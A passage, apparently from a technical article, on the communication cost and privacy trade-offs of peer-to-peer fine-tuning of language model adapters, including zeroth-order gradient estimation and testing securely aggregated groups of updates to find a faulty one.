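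Communication grows with the square of the number of peers. For ten peers and the Qwen adapter, each peer would send very roughly 8 gigabytes per round, about a hundred times the size of its update. Egger and Bitar reduce this by having peers estimate the slope of the loss in random directions instead of sending full gradients. They report competitive accuracy when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large under attack. Training both adapter factors instead of freezing A would also require more peers for reconstruction, because the distances between the factors' products lead to polynomials of twice the degree.

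Under secure aggregation, the group can still test the merged candidate, but if it fails, nobody knows whose update to remove. The coordinator could divide twenty peers into four groups of five, combine each group's updates securely, and test the four results separately. If one result failed, the search would narrow to five peers. But each update would be hidden among only four others, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, groups of about that size did not provide enough privacy from the server.
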